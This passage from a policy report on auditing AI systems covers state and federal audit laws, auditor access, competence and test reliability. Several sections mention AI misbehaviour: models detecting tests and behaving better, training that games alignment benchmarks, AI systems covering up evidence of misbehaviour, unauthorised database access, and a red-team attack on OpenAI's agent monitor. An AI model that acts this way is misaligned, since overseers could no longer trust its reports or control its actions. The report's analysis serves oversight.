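The federal proposals could also pre-empt, or override, state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it passed. That would probably suspend the Illinois audit, along with much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 1. New York City's bias audits would probably survive, because they govern how employers use a tool rather than how developers build a model.

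Supporters want to avoid having different rules in different states. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors promise uniform national standards in their summary. The argument has some force because a company can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

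So far, though, the state laws are fairly consistent. The three share most of their definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet the usual deadline in all of them. Illinois also requires disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a company could apply that rule everywhere too. Even without federal pre-emption, Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent, and a developer may then follow that law instead of the state's. The federal law must require outside audits at least as strict as the state's, so one that required only disclosure would not qualify.

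House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected to its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued earlier that any federal law should let agencies set binding minimum standards and update them, which SB 53 does not do.

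The three-year freeze would begin when the draft became law, but the federal audits could not start until the government had licensed some IVOs. If that took 18 months, developers would spend half of the freeze with no required audit, and those in Illinois would have less oversight than without the federal law. Congress could avoid this gap by suspending the state audits only once the first federal ones were due.

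## What auditors may see and how far tests can be trusted

The result of any government-required audit depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot can't find out whether the company ignored a warning, and the company's files alone don't show what the chatbot would tell a user.

### Four levels of access

With **queries only**, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the answers, as any customer could. This is enough to check whether the system treats similar people differently. For example, an auditor could send a bank's chatbot 500 pairs of loan enquiries that differ only in the customer's name and compare the answers. Queries can't show why the answers differ, and they are weak evidence about rare failures. If an auditor asks *n* questions and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at the usual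 95% confidence level). After 1,000 good answers, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 bad answers a day from a system that answers a million questions a day.

**Internal scores** are the numbers a system calculates before it produces its output, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.5% of the time, an auditor who asks 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing only refusals. An auditor who can see the probabilities may notice the small chance of a reply that begins by agreeing. With a hiring tool, an auditor can use the scores to compare groups at every possible cut-off. The scores don't show how the system came to score people or words that way.

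With the **model weights and training data**, an auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what someone who stole it could do. They can also search the training data for the test questions. Suppose the pass mark on a safety test is 90% and a model answers exactly 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 400 of the questions turn out to be in its training data. If it got 392 of those right, it got only 508 of the other 600, or 85%, and would have failed on unfamiliar questions. But the auditor can't tell from the weights or data whether anyone at the company acts on a bad result.

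**Company documents and staff** can show auditors whether the company's public claims match its private evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review part of a risk report by Anthropic. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests because documents alone could not show what the model could do.

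An auditor can have one of these levels without the others, and some questions need several at once. In 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A customer could not have accessed that system, and its documentation is unlikely to have listed flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

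### What the laws grant

| Law | What the auditor may see | Restrictions | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The data that the employer or vendor supplies | None specified | The public, as a summary |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The company may require on-site review and confidentiality, and limit notes and copies | The public and the state, with redactions |
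| California, AB 1405 | No right of access | The auditor must report material gaps in evidence and access | The auditee |
| EU AI Act, for notified bodies | Technical documentation and, where relevant, data; the model's parameters only if other evidence proves insufficient | Security safeguards | The provider |

The Illinois clause mentions "materials" but not interviews or the model itself. A developer could argue that auditors who only check compliance don't need the weights, since they can check the logs to see whether a test took place. Refusing interviews would be harder, because the auditor must assess whether senior safety staff have real authority. The clause sets no procedure for settling such a dispute.

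The limits on notes and copies make sense because an auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

But an auditor who can't keep copies will struggle to defend a finding two years later. The Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but the audit clause doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report. California's registered auditors must keep the documents that support their results for ten years. Illinois could get much of the same benefit by having the developer store a sealed copy of the auditor's evidence on its premises.

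California's rules on auditors' reports apply from January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law, the auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a company refuses to show its test logs, the auditor must report the refusal. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards count as meeting the reporting requirements if they cover the required subject matter. The weakness is that the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. Illinois auditors have a right of access but need only describe the kind of information they reviewed, so a reader has to work out what was missing. A law that gave auditors a right of access and also required them to report gaps would be stronger than either state's law.

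Where no law applies, auditors need the developer's permission for access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month later, Anthropic announced unusually broad access for METR, including company equipment and internal tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result, estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. This wasn't quite an audit, because METR measured the speed-up without checking it against a requirement. But like METR, Illinois auditors will see more than they can publish.

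METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

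Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

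The differences between Anthropic's public and private reports are more relevant to auditing. The public version put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, which nobody could have checked from the public report alone.

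The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. For these redactions it gives a narrower reason, that the information could speed up other AI developers. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, repeated the narrower reason in a letter to a British House of Commons committee and did not mention malicious actors. Speeding up rivals is a safety problem if the whole field is moving too fast, as Anthropic's chief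 executive thinks. But any company would also want to keep its trade secrets from rivals, and an outsider can't tell which concern decided a particular redaction.

Readers can be less sure of the result because of the redactions. METR's main benchmark analysis gives a speed-up factor of 1.9, but other methods give factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" partly because of evidence that readers can't see, so they have to trust its judgement, as METR acknowledged. White accepted that the redactions make the work hard to verify.

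White also refused to give the committee the full report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. That is right as long as the committee can keep the report confidential. Illinois officials could also be unable to see a full report, because they are entitled only to the redacted audit report.

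Less access can mean fewer redactions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it was shallower than a review with more access could have been. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and readers saw the full review.

A law could at least have the auditor judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in a March review of another Anthropic report, reading it in full before assessing the company's redactions against four criteria. An auditor could report unnecessary redactions without revealing their contents.

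### Why a passed test may mislead

Even with full access, an auditor may be looking at a test that doesn't predict how the system will behave in use.

The test cases may be **unrepresentative**. METR (2026) had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and probably underestimated the speedup. Safety tests can have the same problem. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of English conversations and 12% of Spanish ones, and 30% of its conversations are in Spanish, a test only in English would find a failure rate of 2% when the overall rate is 5%.

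The company may **update the model** after the audit. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November, and by then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An update can also make a bad result obsolete. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring system tested the July version. OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws affecting the live system, but METR hasn't verified this, so a reader of the October report doesn't know how secure the system is now.

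Developers may **know the test in advance**, which matters even if they don't cheat. Questions from a public test end up on websites that developers later use as training data. Developers may also train a model on similar problems until it does well on that kind of test and not much else. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks companies use to report on alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend).

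Finally, a model may **detect that it is being tested** and behave better than it otherwise would. Some models' reasoning has included statements that they were probably being tested. Such a statement doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in that test weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 test scenarios but recognises 480 of them as tests. If only the other 20 reveal how it behaves in ordinary use, its true rate of bad behaviour could be as high as 14%. If all 500 counted, the upper limit would be 0.6%. The 14% figure is probably too pessimistic, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but an auditor can't easily check whether it does.

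### Remedies and the evidence for them

Repeat audits can catch changes in risk after updates, and METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research give some support for them. In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk from the company's February model was very low, and in November it thought the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. A single review in the spring would have missed the change. But METR also had much better access the second time, so repetition only partly explains the different finding. A full audit after every update would be impractical, but a rule could require the developer to rerun a fixed set of tests after each significant change and call the auditor back if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

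Keeping test questions secret addresses the risk that a model may have seen them in advance. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the strongest ones scored about the same on both. This is good evidence that public tests can overstate a model's ability, but the study covered only arithmetic and models that are now old.

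Test questions are hard to keep secret, because an auditor who sends them through the company's servers has shown them to the company. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An auditor could get some secrecy and some repeatability by publishing each set of questions when it retires them.

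Keeping test questions secret does little to stop a model from recognizing a test, because a secret question can still look like one. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and US regulators made the fraud public in 2015. The closest equivalent for AI is to test models on tasks copied from real use, or to study their behavior outside tests.

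Incident data serves the second purpose and also picks up rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of finding the problem, but a service used a million times a day will have about 100 failures daily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes once-hypothetical dangers that have now occurred in documented incidents, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

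But incidents come to light only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices and reports them. The records may also be unreliable. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their other critical security systems. An auditor who relies on a company's incident log therefore has to check which people and AI systems can edit it.

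## Who is competent to audit an AI system

An auditor with full access to a company still has to know what to look for. The new laws generally require a competent auditor, but most don't define competence in detail or require anyone to test for it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a company claims that its companion chatbot, which is designed for long, personal conversations, refers a child to a crisis line whenever the child mentions self-harm. As proof, the company gives the auditor a log of 1,000 tests, of which the chatbot passed 990. The auditor needs four kinds of knowledge to judge this claim.

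An auditor who understands AI models would notice that every test in the log consists of a single message. Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so the log provides little evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a child who has been talking to it for an hour.

An auditor who knows the **field of use**, in this case child safety, would notice that the tests use words like "suicide", while teenagers often use slang that adults and filters miss.

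An auditor who knows the law would check more than the chatbot's answers. A new California law, for example, also requires a default limit of one hour per session, which only a parent can change.

An auditor who knows **audit method** would check the test log itself. If 5% of its entries are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling the log can't reveal deleted tests, so the auditor also has to check that every test in a separate record, such as the server's, appears in the log.

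### An accounting firm and a research group

Few organisations have all four. For example, an accounting firm may have no model testers, and a research group that has tested models for years may never have done an attestation, an accountant's formal report on whether a claim is true.

| Knowledge | Accounting firm | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Accepts the single-message tests | Tries 40-message conversations and finds missed referrals |
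| Field of use | Needs a child-safety expert | Needs a child-safety expert |
| Law | Compares the company's settings with each legal duty | Tests the answers and overlooks the session limit |
| Audit method | Finds 200 failed tests missing from the log | Assumes the log is complete |

Restoring the missing tests lowered the chatbot's pass rate from 99% to 82.5% (990 of 1,200). The research group would have missed this, and the accounting firm would have missed the failures in long conversations, so either could have signed a wrong report in good faith.

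Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), co-founders of an AI assurance company, discuss the same two candidates, accounting firms and evaluation laboratories, in their newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They expect accounting firms to hire the technical staff they need but to struggle to fit model expertise into their audit methods. Evaluation laboratories have the expertise, they write, but test models rather than attest to compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit. They add that Illinois forbids such ties, but this overstates the act, which forbids a financial interest. An unpaid research project might not create one.

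Whether an accounting firm or a research group is closer to ready depends on the audit. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its written promises, which is close to what accounting firms already do. If the auditor also has to judge whether those promises are good enough, the research group has the advantage, because audit methods are easier to learn from a textbook than the ways frontier models fail.

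Someone has to sign a joint team's report, and these teams work best if that person knows enough about every part of the audit to ask, for instance, why all the tests were one message long. A partner at an accounting firm who can't tell a good model test from a bad one can only trust the specialist who ran it.

### How a state can decide who qualifies

| Approach | Example | Who judges competence | When |
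|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Illinois | The developer that hires the auditor | When it hires, with possible action by the attorney general later |
| Register | California, AB 1405 | The auditor itself | Before each audit, with possible action by the state after a complaint |
| Designation | California, SB 813; EU notified bodies | A government agency | Before the auditor gets the title |
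| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body | Before and at intervals afterwards |
| Licence | Virginia, under study | A government agency | Before the auditor may work as a licensed assessor |

A general standard of competence is the quickest to write. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that no licence, certificate, register or disciplinary board supports this standard.

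The wording excludes an accounting firm that has never worked with model experts, but it's less clear whether it excludes the research group. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accountants' rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to check a test for biological weapons. The group could argue that it follows the parts that carry over, such as planning the work, documenting the evidence and supervising staff. Nobody has to approve that argument in advance, and the developer being audited decides whether it is convincing.

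### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, gives the state a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones, but it does not test auditors before they register. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, the term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do, or a firm that calculates impact ratios for New York City's bias audits, would not have to register.

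An auditor that registers must file:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are.

An auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure and must report material changes within 90 days. The agency publishes the filings and gives each auditor a number, which must appear in the auditor's advertisements.

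An auditor with no certifications can leave that line of the filing blank and still register. The filings help customers more than they restrict auditors. A company choosing between two firms can see that one follows a published standard and the other uses its own method, and a rival or an academic can publicly criticise that method.

The competence rule applies to each audit rather than to registration. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. Under this rule, the accounting firm and the research group could audit the companion chatbot together, but neither could do it alone. The person who signs doesn't have to understand the specialists' work. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards to the extent that suitable ones are available, but for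 many AI systems few are.

Licensed accountants must register, but if they follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence. This may make little difference in practice, because the profession's attestation standards already require a team to know the subject or bring in specialists who do. But the exemption also covers any competence standards the agency later adopts under the same clause. If the agency used that clause to require every team to include someone who has tested language models, the research group would have to comply, while the accounting firm could rely on its professional standards instead.

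Discipline starts with a complaint, which anyone can file through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants. An auditor's own employees are best placed to notice a poor audit, and the company under audit has less reason to complain if the auditor missed something. The law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report violations.

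The agency must also state prominently that registration "does not constitute recommendation or endorsement" by California. The disclaimer is accurate, because the state will not have tested anyone. But customers will see the state registration number in every advertisement, and many will never visit the page with the disclaimer.

The agency estimated that the auditor register in an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were $5 million and 50 auditors registered, the cap would allow an average fee of $100,000. A large accounting firm could pay that easily, but a research group with ten staff might decide not to register. The state could avoid this by basing fees on revenue or covering part of the cost itself.

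### What is left of SB 813

California's other new law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO), under a voluntary scheme. The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs for their demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so.

California's SB 813 requires the agency to publish rules for IVOs by January 2028. The rules must cover what applicants have to submit, the criteria for designation, and the procedure for suspending or ending it. The law sets no date for the first designation, although some descriptions suggest that California will have IVOs by that deadline.

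Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, with enough documentation for the agency to verify their claims. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Universities and nonprofits can apply, so the research group would be eligible. It might do better than the accounting firm, because the criteria emphasise risk assessment and don't mention attestation experience.

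In an earlier version of the bill, the attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models as safe. According to the bill's history in SB 813, a developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it.

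By summer 2026 the bill centred instead on a state commission that would write two sets of standards, one defining the minimum needed to comply with state law and the other recognising systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, as the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, noted in a letter to the bill's author.

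The Chamber's objection was reasonable, but the cut means the agency will decide who is good at assessing AI even though the state hasn't settled what a good assessment measures. Two IVOs could use different tests on the same chatbot, reach opposite conclusions, and both keep their designation. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. These groups may eventually settle what assessments should measure, but the law only requires the agency to report their findings to the legislature.

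### California's chatbot audits

The day after he signed those two laws, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which does require outside audits. Known as Adam's Law, it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

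Starting in July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks. They must have an outside child safety audit by January 2029 or before they first release the chatbot, whichever is later. They need another every two years and before any major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

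The auditor examines whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and must describe the tests of the company's safeguards. The company gives the state's attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

Several similar attempts had failed. A 2025 law on companion chatbots passed only after legislators removed its audit clause, and Newsom vetoed another 2025 bill, an earlier version of which had included one. In 2026 two matching bills, SB 1119 in the Senate and one in the Assembly, moved through the legislature together. The Assembly's bill stopped on 30 August, when the Senate moved it to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

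SB 1119 lost most of its rules on auditors before it became law. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to set eligibility requirements and professional standards for auditors by January 2028, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, a committee analysis. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has two versions of the audit clause. The longer one requires demonstrated competence, adherence to professional auditing standards and a lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if AB 1405 has not taken effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 is now law and takes effect on that date, so the shorter version applies, which leaves auditors' qualifications to the register.

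Avoiding two sets of rules makes sense, but the dates leave a gap. Existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029, and auditors don't have to register until that day. AB 1405's competence rule covers only registered auditors. A company could therefore commission its first audit in 2028 from a firm that no California competence rule covers, and the next audit would not be due until about 2030. The agency could narrow the gap by opening the register early, though it can't make anyone join before 2029. The legislature could close it by applying the competence rule to child safety audits from 2028.

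### How Europe designates notified bodies

The European Union checks competence before an assessor starts work. An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own member state. The application lists the kinds of AI system the organisation wants to assess and usually includes a certificate from the national accreditation body. An applicant without a certificate has to supply other evidence that it meets the requirements.

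If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The organisation can begin work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if the organisation has no accreditation certificate. The Commission can later investigate doubts about the organisation's competence, and the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

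The AI Act requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the act's requirements. The body may use outside specialists, but it must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work. This requirement addresses the weakness of joint teams better than California's rule does, because an accounting firm could not qualify just by hiring the research group for a month and signing off on its work.

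The rules on designation took effect in August 2025, so there were no notified bodies for AI before then. Three months later, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, citing slow designation as one reason. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists each body once its designation is complete.

Experience with medical devices suggests the number of notified bodies for AI will grow slowly. The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, and existing notified bodies had to apply again. Only about 20 had completed the process when the rules began to apply in May 2021. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Notified bodies for AI should face less pressure at first, because few companies other than makers of biometric systems and of products such as medical devices will need one.

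### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

The accreditation route has its own AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation uses or develops AI. Certifiers audit companies against this standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for management system certifiers. A certifier has to define what its staff must know for each task, including reviewing a client's application, doing the audit and deciding whether to issue a certificate. The audit team needs to understand AI systems and their risks as well as management systems. The certifier must also allow enough time for the audit, which makes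 it harder to win clients by offering a very short one. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against the standard, partly by watching them at work.

This is the closest thing to a ready-made qualification for an audit like the one in Illinois, where the auditor has to assess internal controls. It covers audit method well and includes some knowledge of AI. But the certificate applies only to the management system, and a company can have clear responsibilities, complete records and regular reviews and still release a dangerous model. An accredited certifier doing its job properly would find the deleted tests in the chatbot log, but might never test the chatbot in a long conversation.

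A state could rely on this standard in part. Registered auditors in California already have to list their accreditations, so customers will be able to see who has one. The state could also accept accreditation as one way to show knowledge of audit method, while requiring separate evidence that someone on the team can test models.

### Virginia's study

Virginia's House Bill 797, as introduced in January 2026, would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new advisory board would have helped license and audit these organisations (VPAP, 2026). The legislature decided instead to have its Joint Commission on Technology and Science study licensing first.

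The Virginia General Assembly directed the commission to study how other states assess AI models and what a system of IVOs would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026. If the commission recommends such a system, the law requires it to also evaluate whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports outside audits, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). But the law also allows the commission to recommend against IVOs.

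A licence would be stricter than California's register only if applicants could fail, and it would require officials who can judge them. A state agency that can't afford experts on AI models would end up judging applicants by their CVs. The federal proposals to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) partly avoid this problem by giving the job to a centre that already tests AI models.

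### Should standards come first?

Trade groups argue that California and other states have done things in the wrong order. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Few people can audit AI systems well, and they share no agreed method.
2. Without an agreed method, a state can't tell good auditors from bad ones.
3. If a state registers or designates auditors anyway, it gives them credibility they haven't earned and may entrench poor methods.
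4. Standards bodies will develop the method without a legal duty to audit.

If this argument is right, registers and duties to audit should wait. Supporters of the laws mostly accept the first premise but reject the last, because they think standards will not form until someone is required to use them.

In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405 and called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the California bills, agreed that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified.

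The evidence mostly supports them. Only 11 auditors did all the New York City bias audits that researchers could find, and few published AI audits of any kind cite an established standard. But "virtually non-existent" is an exaggeration, since the Business Software Alliance itself notes that the international committee on AI standards has published more than 20 standards. The main gap is the lack of agreement on how to test a particular kind of system and what result is good enough.

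The Business Software Alliance complains that SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. This is a fair criticism of the law, but a state could check all four today, which suggests that states can tell good auditors from bad ones.

The agency could also test applicants by planting 20 faults in a small model and a set of fictional company records, then giving each applicant two weeks to find the faults. These might include a deleted test, a safeguard that fails in long conversations and a safety officer with no authority. Finding 17 of them would be better evidence of competence than a CV. Accredited laboratories already take part in similar exercises, in which they analyse identical samples and compare their results. The agency could score the test without agreement on the best audit method, because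 it would know which faults it had planted.

Customers are likely to read a state registration number as a sign of competence, even when the auditor hasn't earned that credibility. This is a better argument for adding an entrance test than for having no register, since bad auditors can already sell their services without a register, and having one at least gives the state a way to remove them.

The worry about entrenching poor methods applies more to SB 813 than to AB 1405, which has auditors disclose their methods but doesn't choose among them. Under SB 813, if the agency designates three organisations that all use the same benchmark, companies may train their models to do well on it, and a newcomer with a better test may struggle to get designated. TechNet, another trade group, also fears that states will adopt incompatible rules, and mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme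 in Connecticut. States could limit that problem by accepting each other's designations.

The two sides disagree most about whether standards need demand, and history partly supports each. Malackowski and Malackowski think that the sequence "never varies": someone finds a way to measure a new technology, a profession forms around the measurement, and then the market trusts it. One of their examples is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 because insurers were worried about fires. No law had to create that demand, because insurers were already paying for burnt buildings. AI companies' insurers may one day demand tests too, but most victims of a biased or unsafe system have no insurer pressing for tests on their behalf.

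Financial auditing, another of their examples, doesn't follow the sequence, because the duty to audit came before the standards. Congress made audits of listed companies a general requirement in 1933 and 1934, when the United States had licensed accountants but hardly any formal auditing standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had not inspected the stock in its warehouses, and the profession did not then require them to. The fraud led the accountants' professional body to make such inspections standard practice within a year.

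Many of the audits New York City required were poor when nobody checked the auditors, which should caution supporters of mandatory audits. Opponents should also be cautious, because India's fairness standard and free tool are voluntary and show little sign of use.

In most fields, good standards seem to require both a duty to audit and someone who reviews the audits and penalises bad ones. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find out what AI should be tested against was to build a prototype testing system and learn from it. An audit duty that covers a few large companies, with published results and a review after two or three years, would serve as such a prototype.

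### How many auditors the new duties need

The shortage matters less for audits of frontier developers than for some other duties. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If six people worked full time on a similar audit, it would take 66 person-weeks. Auditing ten frontier developers once a year would therefore take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time auditors each working 46 weeks. They would have to understand frontier models, and developers can pay people with that knowledge far more to build models than an auditing organization can pay them to check models. Even so, the United States can probably find a team of that size by 2028.

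The workload for child safety audits also looks manageable. The California Legislature's analysis cites an estimate of over 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide, and the revenue threshold will exempt many of their makers until 2032. Even if 100 companies each needed one person to spend 20 weeks on an audit every two years, the work would total 1,000 person-weeks a year, enough to occupy about 22 auditors.

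A broad audit duty would require many more auditors. As it stood in July 2026, another California bill, AB 1018, would have required outside audits of companies that develop systems for consequential decisions about people. If a law like that covered 5,000 developers and each yearly audit took ten person-weeks, it would need almost 1,100 full-time auditors. Nothing suggests that so many exist, and a law that required all these audits at once would probably produce thousands of poor ones by inexperienced auditors. The trade groups are right that it is too early for a duty of that size. A legislature could still start with the largest developers or the most harmful uses, and extend the duty as more auditors pass a test.

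## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent auditor may still soften a report to please the company that hired it. An auditor is independent if it has no interest that could bias its findings. Such an interest can bias even an honest auditor, because an audit involves many small judgements, such as which records to sample or whether to call a late test a "material" deviation.

### Four ties between auditor and auditee

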